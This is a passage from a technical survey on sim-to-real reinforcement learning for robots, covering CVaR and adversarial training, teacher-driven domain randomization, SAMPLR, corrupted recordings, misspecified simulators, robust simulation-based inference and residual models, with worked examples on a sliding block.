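CVaR can also be described as a game. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy that acts in an unknown environment and can learn about it along the way. They prove that the CVaR of its return equals its ordinary expected return against an adversary who changes the probabilities within a budget:

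CVaR_α(R) = min over δ and κ of E_{δ,κ}[R], subject to δ(ξ) × κ_1 × κ_2 × … × κ_H ≤ 1/α.

The adversary multiplies the prior probability of each setting ξ by δ(ξ) and the probability of the state change at step t by κ_t. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1. The limit applies to every setting and every possible rollout of H steps.

The result holds because averaging over the worst tenth of rollouts multiplies the probability of each by 10 and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. This gives the lowest average possible when no probability can rise by more than a factor of 10. The probability of a rollout is the prior probability of its setting times the probabilities of its state changes, so the adversary can divide the factor of 10 among them. For example, it could make a wet floor twice as likely and a bad skid on that floor five times as likely.

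The policy is therefore cautious about both unknown parameters and chance events during a run. As real data narrow p_φ, the adversary has fewer plausible settings to shift probability among, so the policy becomes less cautious about the parameters but remains cautious about chance events.

When α is small, the budget can drastically change how the agent behaves. In one of Rigter and colleagues' tests, an agent starts with 10 units of money and bets for six rounds without knowing its chance of winning. Maximizing the expected return left it with 59.4 units on average, but with nothing in the worst 3% of games. Maximizing CVaR at α = 0.03 left it with 10 units on average, so it hardly bet. The prior gives only about a 7% chance that the odds are against the agent, but a budget of 1/0.03 ≈ 33 lets the adversary make that certain.

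In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a destination over roads with unknown travel times. Planning for the worst fifth of journeys raised the average return over that fifth from 21.5 to 27.8, but lowered the overall average from 50.2 to 38.3. The planner searches through possible moves by the car and an adversary, and it needed over three minutes of computation per journey on this small map. EPOpt selects rollouts more crudely, but it works with neural networks and continuous motion.

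### An adversary that pushes the robot

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second policy to disturb the first, instead of reweighting a distribution. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat a modelling error as an extra force. If the real floor has friction 0.6 instead of 0.5, an additional 0.98 N opposes the sliding 1 kg block's motion. An adversary that can apply up to 1 N along the block's path can therefore imitate any friction from about 0.4 to 0.6.

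The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the robot's policy fixed. In the hopper task, the adversary pushes on the foot. It learned to hold the hopper back while it was in the air and to reduce the foot's grip on the ground during contact.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. When they changed the torso mass and friction of the hopper and the half-cheetah, RARL policies got higher rewards than ordinary ones for most combinations of mass and friction. In the unchanged simulators, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah and 3,590 on the hopper, while the best ordinary policy scored 5,093 and 3,614. In these tasks, all of them simulated, RARL therefore made policies more robust with little loss of reward in the unchanged simulators.

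The maximum force replaces α but is much harder to choose. An α of 0.1 has the same meaning for every robot, while a force that barely disturbs one robot can knock over another. An adversary that is too strong makes learning unstable or the task impossible. The forces also don't depend on p_φ. The 1 N adversary can brake the block on one part of the slide and push it forward on the next, which no constant friction would do. Even data that determine the friction precisely don't limit the forces it can apply.

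A policy may also learn to resist only the adversary it trained with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) addresses this by training with a group of adversaries and updating the policy using the few it performs worst against. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) introduces a method called RACER and tests it more strictly. After training, the researchers freeze the robot's policy and train a new adversary to defeat it. They compare RACER with four other methods on four simulated tasks, and report that RACER's robustness to changes in mass and friction improved noticeably faster over the first 50 to 80 iterations. Withstanding a new adversary is better evidence of robustness than withstanding the one used in training, but neither shows how the policy would perform on hardware.

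### Teachers that choose the simulator

Other methods let a learning program, often called a teacher, choose the simulator parameters within ranges set by the engineer. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) runs the current policy in a simulator chosen by the teacher and in a reference simulator with default parameters. The teacher gets a higher reward when a classifier can tell the two rollouts apart. Several copies of the teacher learn at once, with a term that pushes them apart so that they don't all choose the same simulator.

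In a simulated moon-landing task, weak engines made landing hardest. Policies trained with engine strengths drawn uniformly from 8 to 20 failed when the engine was weak, while policies trained on strengths the teacher chose did nearly as well with weak engines as policies trained on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. Mehta and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real four-jointed arm, manually changing its motor torque or the friction of a puck. Across 125 trials per method and condition, the teacher-trained policies did as well as or better than those trained with uniform randomization, and their results varied less.

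The teacher selects simulators that produce unusual behaviour, which can include those where the task is hopeless. In their initial experiments, Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go as low as 6, although landing is almost impossible below about 8. The teacher concentrated on the weakest engines, and the policies degenerated. The researchers identified the problem from the teacher's choices and raised the lower limit.

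A teacher that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing simulators where the task is impossible. The regret of a policy in a simulator is the best return achievable there minus the policy's return. If the task is impossible, even the best policy fails, so the regret is zero. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so PAIRED (2020) estimates regret by training two students, an antagonist and a protagonist. The teacher designs environments to maximize the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.

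This estimate can go wrong too. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) found that in a car-racing task, PAIRED's teacher often exploited the difference between the students by drawing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, so the protagonist got little practice on difficult ones. Jiang got better results by generating tracks at random and replaying the ones with the highest estimated regret. Those tracks also looked more like circuits designed by people.

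### How selection undoes a learned distribution

A learned distribution specifies which parameter values are possible and how often each should occur. A teacher that selects simulators for their difficulty changes how often the policy trains on each value. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to see.

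Suppose there is hidden ice in 10% of real runs. Driving fast returns 10 on dry ground and −20 on ice, and driving slowly always returns 5. To give the car more practice on ice, a teacher puts it in 60% of the training runs. The average returns are then:

| Policy | Ice in 10% of runs | Ice in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 7 | −8 |
| Drive slowly | 5 | 5 |

The learner chooses to drive slowly and gives up 2 points per run in reality. It would drive slowly whenever ice made up more than a sixth of its training runs. The engineer could have estimated the 10% exactly from real data and still ended up with the wrong policy.

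The shift matters only because the car can't see the ice. If it could, the policy would learn to drive slowly on ice and fast elsewhere, and the frequencies would make no difference. More generally, if the policy's observations so far in a run identify ξ, changing the frequencies doesn't affect the best action, as long as training still includes every value that occurs in reality. If the observations leave ξ uncertain, the changed frequencies act as a wrong prior and affect which action the policy chooses. The block is an extreme case because the robot must choose its only push before seeing any motion.

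CVaR training can produce the same mix. With α = 1/6, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 6, so it raises the share of ice from 10% to 60%. The CVaR of driving fast is −8, and the learner again drives slowly. Here the engineer chose this caution by asking for a policy that does well in the worst sixth of runs and accepting an average loss of 2 points. With the teacher, the caution was an unintended effect of raising the share to 60% to speed up learning. CVaR also starts from the learned probabilities. If new data lowered the share of ice to 1%, the same α would raise it only to 6%, and the car would drive fast.

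### SAMPLR's correction

One simple correction weights each training run by its real frequency divided by its training frequency. Icy runs then count one sixth as much and dry runs 2.25 times as much, which restores the value of 7 for driving fast. But this also removes most of the influence of the extra icy runs, which were included to teach the car to handle ice.

Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps the selected runs and corrects what the policy learns from each step. It works like this:

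1. Replay a simulator with high estimated regret, and let the policy drive in it.
2. At each step, calculate the probabilities of the hidden parameters from their true distribution and from what the car has observed so far.
3. Draw hidden parameters from those probabilities. Put a second simulator in the same physical state with these parameters, and apply the policy's action there.
4. Update the policy with the reward and next state from the second simulator.

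At the start of a run, the car has no sign of ice, so the second simulator contains ice 10% of the time even if the replayed road is frozen. Driving fast is then worth 7, which is the correct value. After a few skids, the calculated probability of ice is much higher, and the policy learns to slow down. The car therefore practises in situations drawn from the selected roads, but learns what to expect in them from the true distribution. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if training reaches an equilibrium, the policy is close to optimal in this sense on every simulator the true distribution allows, including rare ones.

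To isolate the problem, the first SAMPLR experiment has an agent pass through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns 3, and the banana is correct in 30% and earns 10. Always eating the banana is best, with an average return of 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. Training on randomly drawn levels gave an average return of only about 1.0, because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. Selecting levels by regret did even worse, because it kept changing which fruit was usually correct. Selecting only the rooms by regret and drawing the correct fruit at its true frequency worked best. SAMPLR reduces to this simpler correction here, because the fruit affects only the final reward.

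The second experiment used racing tracks with invisible patches of frictionless ice. On average, about 6% of the track was icy. The policies then drove on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, with these average returns over 10 training runs:

| Ice on the test track | Random tracks | Selected by regret | Selected, ice redrawn at its true frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
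| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Under the true distribution, the simpler correction did as well as SAMPLR, but SAMPLR did better on icier tracks because its training included more ice. Uncorrected selection did worst everywhere because it showed the car less ice than random tracks did, the opposite of the problem in the 60% example. This probably happened because dry tracks allow higher returns and therefore larger regrets. Selection by regret can therefore make a policy too bold as well as too cautious.

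SAMPLR needs a simulator that can be reset to any state and the true distribution of the hidden parameters. Such simulators are common, but the true distribution is rarely available. Jiang and colleagues knew it because they had defined it themselves, and their second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. When the distribution must be learned from real rollouts, the best substitute is the learned distribution p_φ. SAMPLR would then keep the policy matched to p_φ, including any errors in it.

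### Altered recordings from the real system

All of these methods assume that the recordings used to learn p_φ have not been tampered with. Xu and colleagues note that attackers may poison the dynamics and rewards used to train a self-driving car, as well as its camera images. EPOpt, SimOpt, BayesSim and DROPO were not tested on deliberately altered recordings, but the block shows how an attack could work.

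Suppose an engineer records ten pushes of 2 N·s on a floor with friction 0.5. Each slide measures 0.41 m, and an attacker changes one of the ten readings to 0.90 m. If the assumed measurement error is 2 cm, the fits are as follows:

| Fitting method | Fitted friction | Real stopping point | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.45 | 0.45 m | −0.0029 |
| Bayesian, one fixed friction | 0.446 ± 0.006 | 0.45 m | −0.0029 |
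| Maximum likelihood with a spread, as in DROPO | 0.49 ± 0.15 | 0.41 m | −0.0090 |
| Least absolute error | 0.50 | 0.50 m | 0 |

The Bayesian posterior is narrow but wrong, with its mean almost nine standard deviations from the true friction. The maximum-likelihood fit is centred closer to the true value, but the false reading inflates its estimate of how much friction varies, so the policy trains for variation that the floor doesn't have. Minimising absolute error gives the median, which stays at 0.41 m as long as fewer than half of the readings are altered. With only three real rollouts per round, as in SimOpt, an attacker who alters two of them can set the median.

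The median can discard the only evidence of a real hazard. If one slide in ten really did cross a slippery patch, the log would contain the same ten numbers, and the wide fit would be the right one. No fitting method can tell from the distances alone whether the patch was real. The engineer needs evidence from outside the log, such as a repeated push over the same spot, a second sensor or a secure record of where the data came from.

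Training on hard cases can amplify an attack. Suppose the road never has ice, but an attacker fakes it in one recorded run in ten, so the learned distribution contains 10% ice. A learner that maximizes average return still drives fast and earns 10 on the real road. A learner that uses CVaR with α = 1/6 raises the weight on the false ice to 60%, drives slowly and earns 5. If the attacker instead hides every icy run on a road that does have ice, the learned probability of ice is zero. CVaR can only multiply that probability by up to 1/α, so it stays zero and CVaR offers no protection against the hidden ice.

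## When no parameter setting reproduces the real system

A simulator is misspecified when no value of ξ gives its rollouts the same probability distribution as real rollouts under the same actions. More data or a better search cannot remove the remaining error, because it comes from the simulator's equations, not its parameter values.

In robotics, common causes include simplified contact models, links modeled as rigid, and motors modeled without delay. Some simulators also leave out part of the state, such as the bend of a rope or the temperature of a motor, so two situations that look identical in simulation develop differently in reality. Fitting ξ can hide these errors under the recorded conditions. For example, extra damping may approximate the effect of a flexible joint at one speed but will be wrong at another.

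### A floor with drag

Suppose the real floor slows the 1 kg block through friction and also through drag proportional to its speed v. The deceleration is μg + cv, with μ = 0.4 and c = 1 per second. The simulator has friction only. A real block that starts at speed v₀ slides

d = v₀/c − (μg/c²) ln(1 + cv₀/(μg)).

An engineer who is unaware of drag would measure the block's sliding distance d and calculate the friction as v₀²/(2gd). The result depends on the block's starting speed in the tests. The table also shows the result when a policy trained at each fitted friction tries to stop the real block at 0.50 m. For a 1 kg block, the push in N·s equals the starting speed in m/s.

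| Speed of test pushes | Real distance | Fitted friction | Push after training | Real stopping point | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.109 m | 0.47 | 2.14 N·s | 0.43 m | −0.0046 |
| 2 m/s | 0.384 m | 0.53 | 2.28 N·s | 0.48 m | −0.0003 |
| 3 m/s | 0.772 m | 0.59 | 2.41 N·s | 0.53 m | −0.0011 |

None of the fits recovers the true friction coefficient of 0.4, and recovering it would not help. A policy trained at 0.4 in the friction-only simulator stops the real block at 0.38 m, for a return of −0.0151, which is worse than every return in the table. The ideal push for the real block is 2.33 N·s, which is optimal in the simulator only at a friction coefficient of 0.55.

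Collecting more data at one speed makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it for other speeds. With a measurement error of 2 cm, 100 pushes at 1 m/s give a posterior of 0.467 ± 0.009, and 10,000 pushes give 0.467 ± 0.001. The value the task needs is ten standard deviations from the posterior mean in the first case and about a hundred in the second.

### The closest setting depends on the data

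Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, review what happens to Bayesian inference in this situation. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the setting

ξ* = argmin over ξ of KL(P_real ‖ P_ξ),

where P_real is the distribution of the real data and P_ξ is the distribution that the simulator produces at ξ. This setting has the highest average log-likelihood, so with enough data it outweighs all the others. Statisticians call ξ* the pseudo-true parameter.

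The same reasoning applies to fitting a whole distribution. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* assumes that some parameter setting matches the real system exactly. When none does, the log-likelihood is still highest for the p_φ whose predictions are closest to the real transitions.

If the block's sliding distance is measured with the same Gaussian error σ in reality and simulation, the divergence for one push is (d_real − d_sim)²/(2σ²). The closest friction therefore minimizes the average squared error in distance. If half of the pushes are at 1 m/s and half at 3 m/s, that friction is 0.593, almost the same as for fast pushes alone. The block slides further after a fast push, so the same error in friction produces a much larger error in distance. Even if only one push in ten is fast, the closest friction is 0.58.

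A fitted spread does not always reveal a conflict like the one between the two speeds. DROPO's distribution did widen when the simulated hopper's torso was too light, but fitting a mean and a spread to the stopping distances in the half-and-half log gives a spread of only about 0.003. A larger spread would help to explain the slow pushes, but it would also predict widely scattered fast pushes, and the real ones consistently land in the same place.

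The parameter setting that best matches the real system depends on the data, so one remedy is to collect data where the policy operates. A policy trained on the slow pushes stops the block at 0.43 m. Refitting the friction to the policy's own push alone and retraining moves the stopping point to 0.491 m, and another round moves it to 0.499 m. The friction converges to 0.55, which is physically wrong but works for this task. Ross and Bagnell proved a guarantee for a related procedure.

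### Why a neural posterior can do worse

BayesSim and NPDR use networks called neural posterior estimators, which can fail in a further way. They learn only from simulated rollouts, and a misspecified simulator may never produce a rollout that resembles the real one.

Suppose the network receives two numbers, the average distances at 1 m/s and at 3 m/s. In the friction-only simulator, the second is nine times the first, apart from measurement error. On the real floor, it is about seven times the first. If each average comes from 100 pushes, the real pair lies nearly twelve standard deviations from the line that the simulated pairs scatter around. The network was not trained on pairs like this, so its answer depends on how it extrapolates and may not be close to ξ*.

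The usual check during training, measuring error on held-out simulations, does not catch this mismatch. Kelly, Warne and colleagues point out that a low error confirms only that the network works on simulated data. They also note that normalizing flows, which NPDR uses, are known to perform poorly on data unlike their training data.

There is more theory for simpler methods. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) concentrates on the setting with the smallest discrepancy even when the simulator is wrong. Whether that setting is useful depends on the chosen summaries and discrepancy. ABC's credible intervals can also mislead, because they generally don't contain ξ* as often as they should.

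A neural posterior doesn't always fail, however. In the review's example, the simulator was a simple time-series model and the data came from a very different one. A neural posterior estimator performed well, while a network trained to estimate the likelihood gave an estimate at the edge of the allowed range. NPDR's simulator also failed to reproduce part of the real Furuta pendulum's motion, but NPDR's policies still succeeded. An engineer can't easily predict whether the posterior will fail.

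### Three remedies from statistics

Kelly, Warne and colleagues group the remedies into robust summaries, generalised Bayesian updates and explicit error models.

A robust summary leaves out features of the data that the simulator cannot reproduce and the engineer doesn't need. The review calls a simulator compatible with a summary if some setting reproduces the summary's expected value. The friction-only simulator is compatible with either distance alone but not with the pair. If the task needs pushes of about 2.3 m/s, the engineer can use the distance at that speed and drop the other. The median is also a robust summary, since the altered slide reading had little effect on it. However, the discarded feature may matter for a later task.

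A generalised Bayesian update replaces the log-likelihood with a loss L that the engineer chooses:

p(ξ | data) ∝ p(ξ) exp(−w Σ_i L(y_i, ξ)),

where y_i is the i-th observation and w sets how strongly the data count. With w = 1 and the negative log-likelihood as the loss, this is Bayes' rule. SimOpt's weights, exp(−c/η), have the same form, with the discrepancy as the loss and 1/η in place of w.

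Lowering w widens the posterior but leaves its centre in the wrong place. With w = 0.01, the 100 slow pushes count as one and give a friction of 0.47 ± 0.09, a range that includes 0.55. Kelly, Warne and colleagues report that lowering w was ineffective or even harmful for likelihoods estimated from simulations. Changing the loss can help more, and they prefer the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of data through the averages of many functions. When those functions are bounded, one extreme reading can shift the result only slightly.

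An explicit error model adds a term for what the simulator gets wrong. In its simplest form,

real summary = simulated summary + Γ,

with one adjustment in Γ for each number in the summary. The method infers Γ together with ξ, starting from a prior that favours zero but allows occasional large values. An adjustment that ends up far from zero points to a part of the data that the simulator can't match.

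For the block, the method's two main choices are to set the friction to 0.59 and adjust the slow distance by 2.4 cm, or to set it to 0.47 and adjust the fast distance by 21 cm. The prior favours the smaller adjustment. The engineer learns that something is wrong, but the result points to the slow pushes even though drag affects the fast ones more. The method also doesn't recover the true friction, because that would require adjusting both distances.

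### Newer methods and their tests

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make neural posteriors reliable under misspecification. Robust variational neural posterior estimation (RVNP), which O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) introduce in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, learns the error model from real data:

1. Train one network to imitate the simulator's likelihood and another to estimate the posterior, using simulations only.
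2. Add Gaussian error to the simulated data, and fit the size and shape of that error together with the posterior, using real observations whose true parameters are unknown.
3. Fix the error model and train the posterior network further on simulations with this error added.

The main version lets the error depend on ξ. The table compares its calibration with that of a plain neural posterior and a method whose error model is fixed in advance. A score of 0 is ideal, and a negative score means the posterior is too confident.

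| Task and mismatch | Plain posterior | Fixed error model | RVNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, with cells missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic, with delayed weekend reports | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum, with 20% noise instead of 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stellar spectra, from an unusual group of stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

RVNP removed the overconfidence in all four tasks, but it was underconfident on the pendulum. Its point estimates on that task were also less accurate than the plain posterior's, with a standardized error of 0.09 compared with 0.06.

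These results used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations per task. O'Callaghan and colleagues found that the method was stable with more than 100 observations but gave poor coverage with very few. SimOpt collected three rollouts per round. Cutting them into thousands of short clips would not obviously help, because the method treats observations as coming from systems with different parameters, and all the clips would come from the same robot. Both error models in the tests have an average error of zero, so they would treat a consistent shift, such as drag shortening every slide, as noise. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest that other applications could use an error model with an offset.

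A wide prior can also produce extreme simulations that take up much of the network's training. In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) use a short ABC run or decision trees to give more weight to simulations that resemble the real data, then train the network on the weighted set. They apply the trained network to plausible error-free versions of the real summary, assuming that each number in the summary has a small error or, occasionally, a large one.

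In one test, the simulator could produce only positive numbers, but 5% of the observations came from a distribution centred on −1. Over 100 data sets, the 95% intervals should have contained the target value about 95 times. They did so 98 times for the version with the ABC run, 85 times for the version with trees, and never for the plain neural posterior. Correcting the summary without weighting the simulations gave 30, and weighting without correction gave 17 or 19, so the method needs both. Because the target was the setting that best reproduces the mean and variance of the contaminated data, good coverage does not show that the method recovered the process behind the uncontaminated 95%.

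In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) change only the summary given to the trained posterior network. A second network learns the distribution of individual data points for each possible summary. Given real data, an optimizer finds the summary whose predicted data are closest to the observations in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The posterior network then uses this summary instead of the one computed from the observations. Khoo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small fraction of outliers changes the posterior only in proportion to that fraction.

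In the tests, each data set had 100 independent observations, up to half of them contaminated. The method generally improved on a plain posterior, but its results could deteriorate under heavy contamination. On an epidemic model with delayed weekend reports, it did worse than a network trained with a fixed error model. The theorem is most relevant to a log in which a few rollouts went wrong, for example because the gripper slipped. It does not cover drag, which affects every push.

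*Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (Zaballa and Hui, 2026) adjusts the learned likelihood by fine-tuning a diffusion model on real data, with a penalty for moving far from the version trained on simulations. The size of the change under each experimental condition helps show where the simulator may be wrong. Fine-tuning improved predictions on 940 cell-signalling measurements.

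None of these four papers tests its method on a robot or uses the posterior to train a policy. A better-calibrated posterior should help when the policy depends on an estimate of how uncertain ξ is, but it doesn't correct the simulator, so the policy still trains on floors without drag.

### Keeping the distribution wider than the fit

A common remedy in robotics is to train on a wider distribution than the data support, hoping that the extra variation covers effects outside ξ. EPOpt provides some evidence for this, since its policies coped with changes in torso mass even when training had not varied it. A wider distribution is most likely to help if the simulator moves much like the real system under some setting in the range, and if the policy can respond during the run.

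Drag satisfies the first of these conditions. At speed v, it slows the block as much as adding cv/g to the friction coefficient would, so the effective coefficient is 0.64 at 2.33 m/s and 0.4 near rest. A robot that keeps hold of the block and measures its position can correct for friction in this range as it moves the block.

When the task allows only a single push, with no later correction, widening the friction distribution can make the result worse. Suppose the engineer has only the slow pushes and trains with equal weight on the fitted friction and on values 0.1 above and below it. The best push falls from 2.14 to 2.07 N·s, and the real block stops at 0.41 m instead of 0.43 m. The return falls from −0.0046 to −0.0083. In simulation, the low frictions send the block far past the target, so training weakens the push, but the real floor requires a stronger one. Adding only higher friction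 values would have helped, but the engineer would have needed to know that the fitted friction was too low.

A second push helps much more than widening the distribution. If the policy trained only at the fitted friction of 0.47 measures the remaining 7 cm and pushes again, the block stops at 0.502 m. When a wide distribution appears to compensate for an unmodelled effect, feedback may therefore explain some of the improvement. Separating the two contributions requires a comparison with a feedback policy trained on a narrow distribution.

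A policy with memory can also make errors after training on a wide range of friction values. Friction is constant within each training run, so when the block slows as it would with a friction of 0.6, the policy will act as if the friction will stay at 0.6. On the real floor, the resistance falls as the block slows. Varying the friction within some training runs would prepare the policy for this.

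Other effects are missing from the simulator's model, so no range of its existing parameters can reproduce them. Changing the friction coefficient does not make a simulated motor respond late, for example, and changing the mass does not make a rigid link spring back. Randomizing the fitted motor parameters did not fix the stiff controllers that Bronars and colleagues tested. An engineer who suspects delay or flexibility has to add it to the simulator, even crudely, before randomization can cover it.

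### Random forces

Random forces on the simulated robot can represent disturbances that no parameter describes. The forces are easy to add, and the engineer doesn't have to identify what causes the disturbances. How much they help depends on how long each force lasts and whether the real error has a consistent direction.

Suppose a simulator draws a force of −0.98, 0 or 0.98 N along the 1 kg block's path once per slide, with equal probability. This is equivalent to varying the friction coefficient by 0.1 in either direction, so training produces the same push as the widened friction range above, with the same poor result. If the simulator redraws the force many times during a slide, the forces mostly cancel and the push barely changes. Because these random forces average zero, they don't reproduce drag, which always opposes the motion.

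Random forces are better suited to disturbances that vary in direction, such as bumps or a cable pulling on the arm. They can also teach a walking robot to recover its balance, whatever disturbed it. An adversary that chooses the forces, as in RARL, could imitate drag closely if it could apply up to 2.3 N, but it could also push the block forward.

### Learning a correction to the simulator

If the simulator's equations are wrong, an engineer can use real data to learn what they lack. A residual model adds a learned correction r to the simulator's prediction f:

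s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ) + r(s_t, a_t).

*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) describes a method from Golemo and colleagues for collecting the training data. For each recorded transition, the engineer puts the simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded action and compares the predicted next state with the real one. A neural network learns to predict the difference. The policy then trains in the corrected simulator.

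A sensor that records the block's speed throughout the slide would show that the real deceleration exceeds the simulated one by cv. The network could learn this difference without a formula for drag. Unlike a fitted friction coefficient, the learned correction can be right at several speeds at once.

The learned correction is reliable only where there are data, though, and pushes at 1 m/s provide data only for speeds from 0 to 1 m/s. If the simulator has the right friction and the correction stays constant above 1 m/s, the policy pushes with 2.20 N·s and the real block stops at 0.45 m. That is better than the 0.43 m from fitting friction alone, but still short of the target. One push at 3 m/s would cover every speed the task requires, so it would be much more useful than another hundred slow ones.

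A flexible correction also makes ξ harder to interpret. A friction of 0.3 with a larger correction produces the same motion as a friction of 0.4 with a smaller one. If the engineer fits friction and the correction freely, both pairs match the data equally well, and the distribution over friction no longer describes the floor. Fitting ξ first and penalizing large corrections gives a single answer, but the friction estimate will then include part of the effect of drag.

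Policy training can also steer the policy toward states where errors in the correction raise the simulated return. Real rollouts of the new policy can reveal this, and adding them to the training data improves the correction in the states the policy reaches.

### When the simulator omits part of the state

A correction based on the current state cannot work if that state lacks the information that determines what happens next. Deng and colleagues study simulators that deliberately leave out much of the real state, because a detailed simulator is slow or hard to build.

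One example is the NAO, a small humanoid robot. Its real state has 30 numbers, including the positions of its joints, but the simulator models it as a point with only a position and a velocity in two dimensions. After a sudden change of direction the robot may be unsteady, but in the simulator it looks the same as a robot standing firmly, even though the two need different actions. The simulated point follows velocity commands perfectly, while the real robot strays well off the path.

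A residual model that sees only the point's position and velocity can at best learn an average over steady and unsteady robots. Deng and colleagues therefore use the history of states and actions, since a recent sharp turn is a sign that the robot may be unsteady. Their method, ASTRA, uses a recurrent neural network to compress this history into a short list of numbers, z. Training adjusts the network so that z can predict

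- the correction to the simulator's next state;
- the reward on the real system;
- the next value of z.

The first of these alone would make the simulator more accurate, but z might lack information the task needs. The other two help z retain information that affects future rewards. The policy also receives z, so it can act differently when the robot is unsteady.

Deng and colleagues tested ASTRA on a real NAO robot, including on a ball-kicking task, and in simulated navigation and humanoid walking. They report that it transferred successfully where other methods, including a strong version of domain randomization, failed. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot had to follow a policy trained on a moving point. Without correction, it hit the wall at a corner. With domain randomization, it reached the goal but did not follow the simulated path. A history-based correction without ASTRA's extra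 training goals led to safer routes, and ASTRA had a higher success rate. In this task, training over a wide range of simulator parameters evidently made up for part of the missing dynamics, and a learned correction made up for more.

The method needs more from the real system than most ways of fitting ξ. The engineer has to record rewards, convert each real state into the simulator's simpler one, and either use the same actions in both systems or supply a controller that translates them. The correction also applies only to histories like the recorded ones. If the robot turned only gently during data collection, neither the correction nor z will be reliable for a policy that learns to turn sharply.

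## When the learner's behaviour shapes the data or the environment

A policy determines which real states the sensors record. It can also change the real system, for example by wearing out a gearbox through hard use or causing people to adapt to the machine. If only the recorded states change, ξ stays the same and old recordings remain valid. But if the system changes, ξ depends on the policy, and an accurate estimate may be out of date soon after the new policy starts running.

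An engineer can rerun an old policy to check whether the system has changed. If the new rollouts match the earlier ones apart from noise, the system probably hasn't changed.

### Fitting a model to one policy's data and running another

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when an engineer fits a model to a fixed batch of real data and then trains a policy in it. "Agnostic" means that the real system need not match any of the candidate models. Let π̂ be the trained policy and π′ any policy to compare it with, such as the best possible one. Written in terms of returns, their bound is

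R_real(π′) − R_real(π̂) ≤ ε_oc + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] H ε_prd.

The terms are as follows:

- ε_oc is how much better π′ does than π̂ inside the fitted model. It is at most zero if training found the model's best policy.
- ε_prd is the model's prediction error on the recorded states and actions. For each one, it adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state.
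- c(π) is the mismatch factor, the largest ratio between how often π visits a state and action and how often they occur in the data.
- H = γC/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.99, H is 9,900 times C.

If a policy spends 20% of its time in conditions that make up 1% of the data, its mismatch factor is at least 20. If the data contain none of those conditions, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Collecting more data from the same source reduces sampling error, but it doesn't change the mismatch or the error of the best available model. Ross and Bagnell construct cases where the loss equals the bound, which shows that the bound is tight.

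The factor c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can be guaranteed to match a policy that spends its time in regions the data don't cover. The factor c(π̂) is more troublesome, because the engineer doesn't know π̂ when collecting the data, and policy training tends to make its mismatch with the data large.

Where data are scarce, a policy tends to move toward conditions in which the model is too optimistic. Suppose a robot can take any of three paths. It has data on one path, and the model correctly predicts a return of −0.01 there. The other two paths each return −0.05, but the model predicts 0 for one and −0.10 for the other. These errors cancel on average, but training still picks the path with a predicted return of 0 because it maximizes predicted return.

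An engineer with only one batch can limit this by sampling all states and actions evenly. However, the mismatch factor can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs, which is very large for a robot. Sampling evenly also requires a way to put the real system into any state.

### Collecting data from each new policy

Ross and Bagnell's alternative adapts DAgger, a method for learning to imitate an expert. It needs a source of exploration data, such as demonstrations or an existing controller, and works like this:

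1. Train a policy in an initial model.
2. Collect new real transitions, half from the exploration source and half from runs of the current policy.
3. Add them to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. Fit the model to the whole collection and train a new policy in it.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy with the best real return.

Half of each round's data comes from the current policy, so nothing can be more than twice as common in that policy's runs as in the new data. If the model is too optimistic about conditions that attract the policy, the next round of data includes those conditions and the fit has to account for them. The bound becomes

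R_real(π′) − R_real(π̂) ≤ ε̄_oc + c(π′) H (ε̄_mdl + ε̄_rgt),

where π̂ is now the best policy found and c(π′) measures mismatch with the exploration data alone. The term ε̄_oc is the average of ε_oc over the rounds, and ε̄_mdl is the error of the best single model on data from all the rounds. The last term, ε̄_rgt, measures how much worse the successive models did on average than that single model. It approaches zero over many rounds if the fitting procedure is a "no-regret" algorithm, which means exactly that this average difference vanishes. The factor c(π̂) has disappeared.

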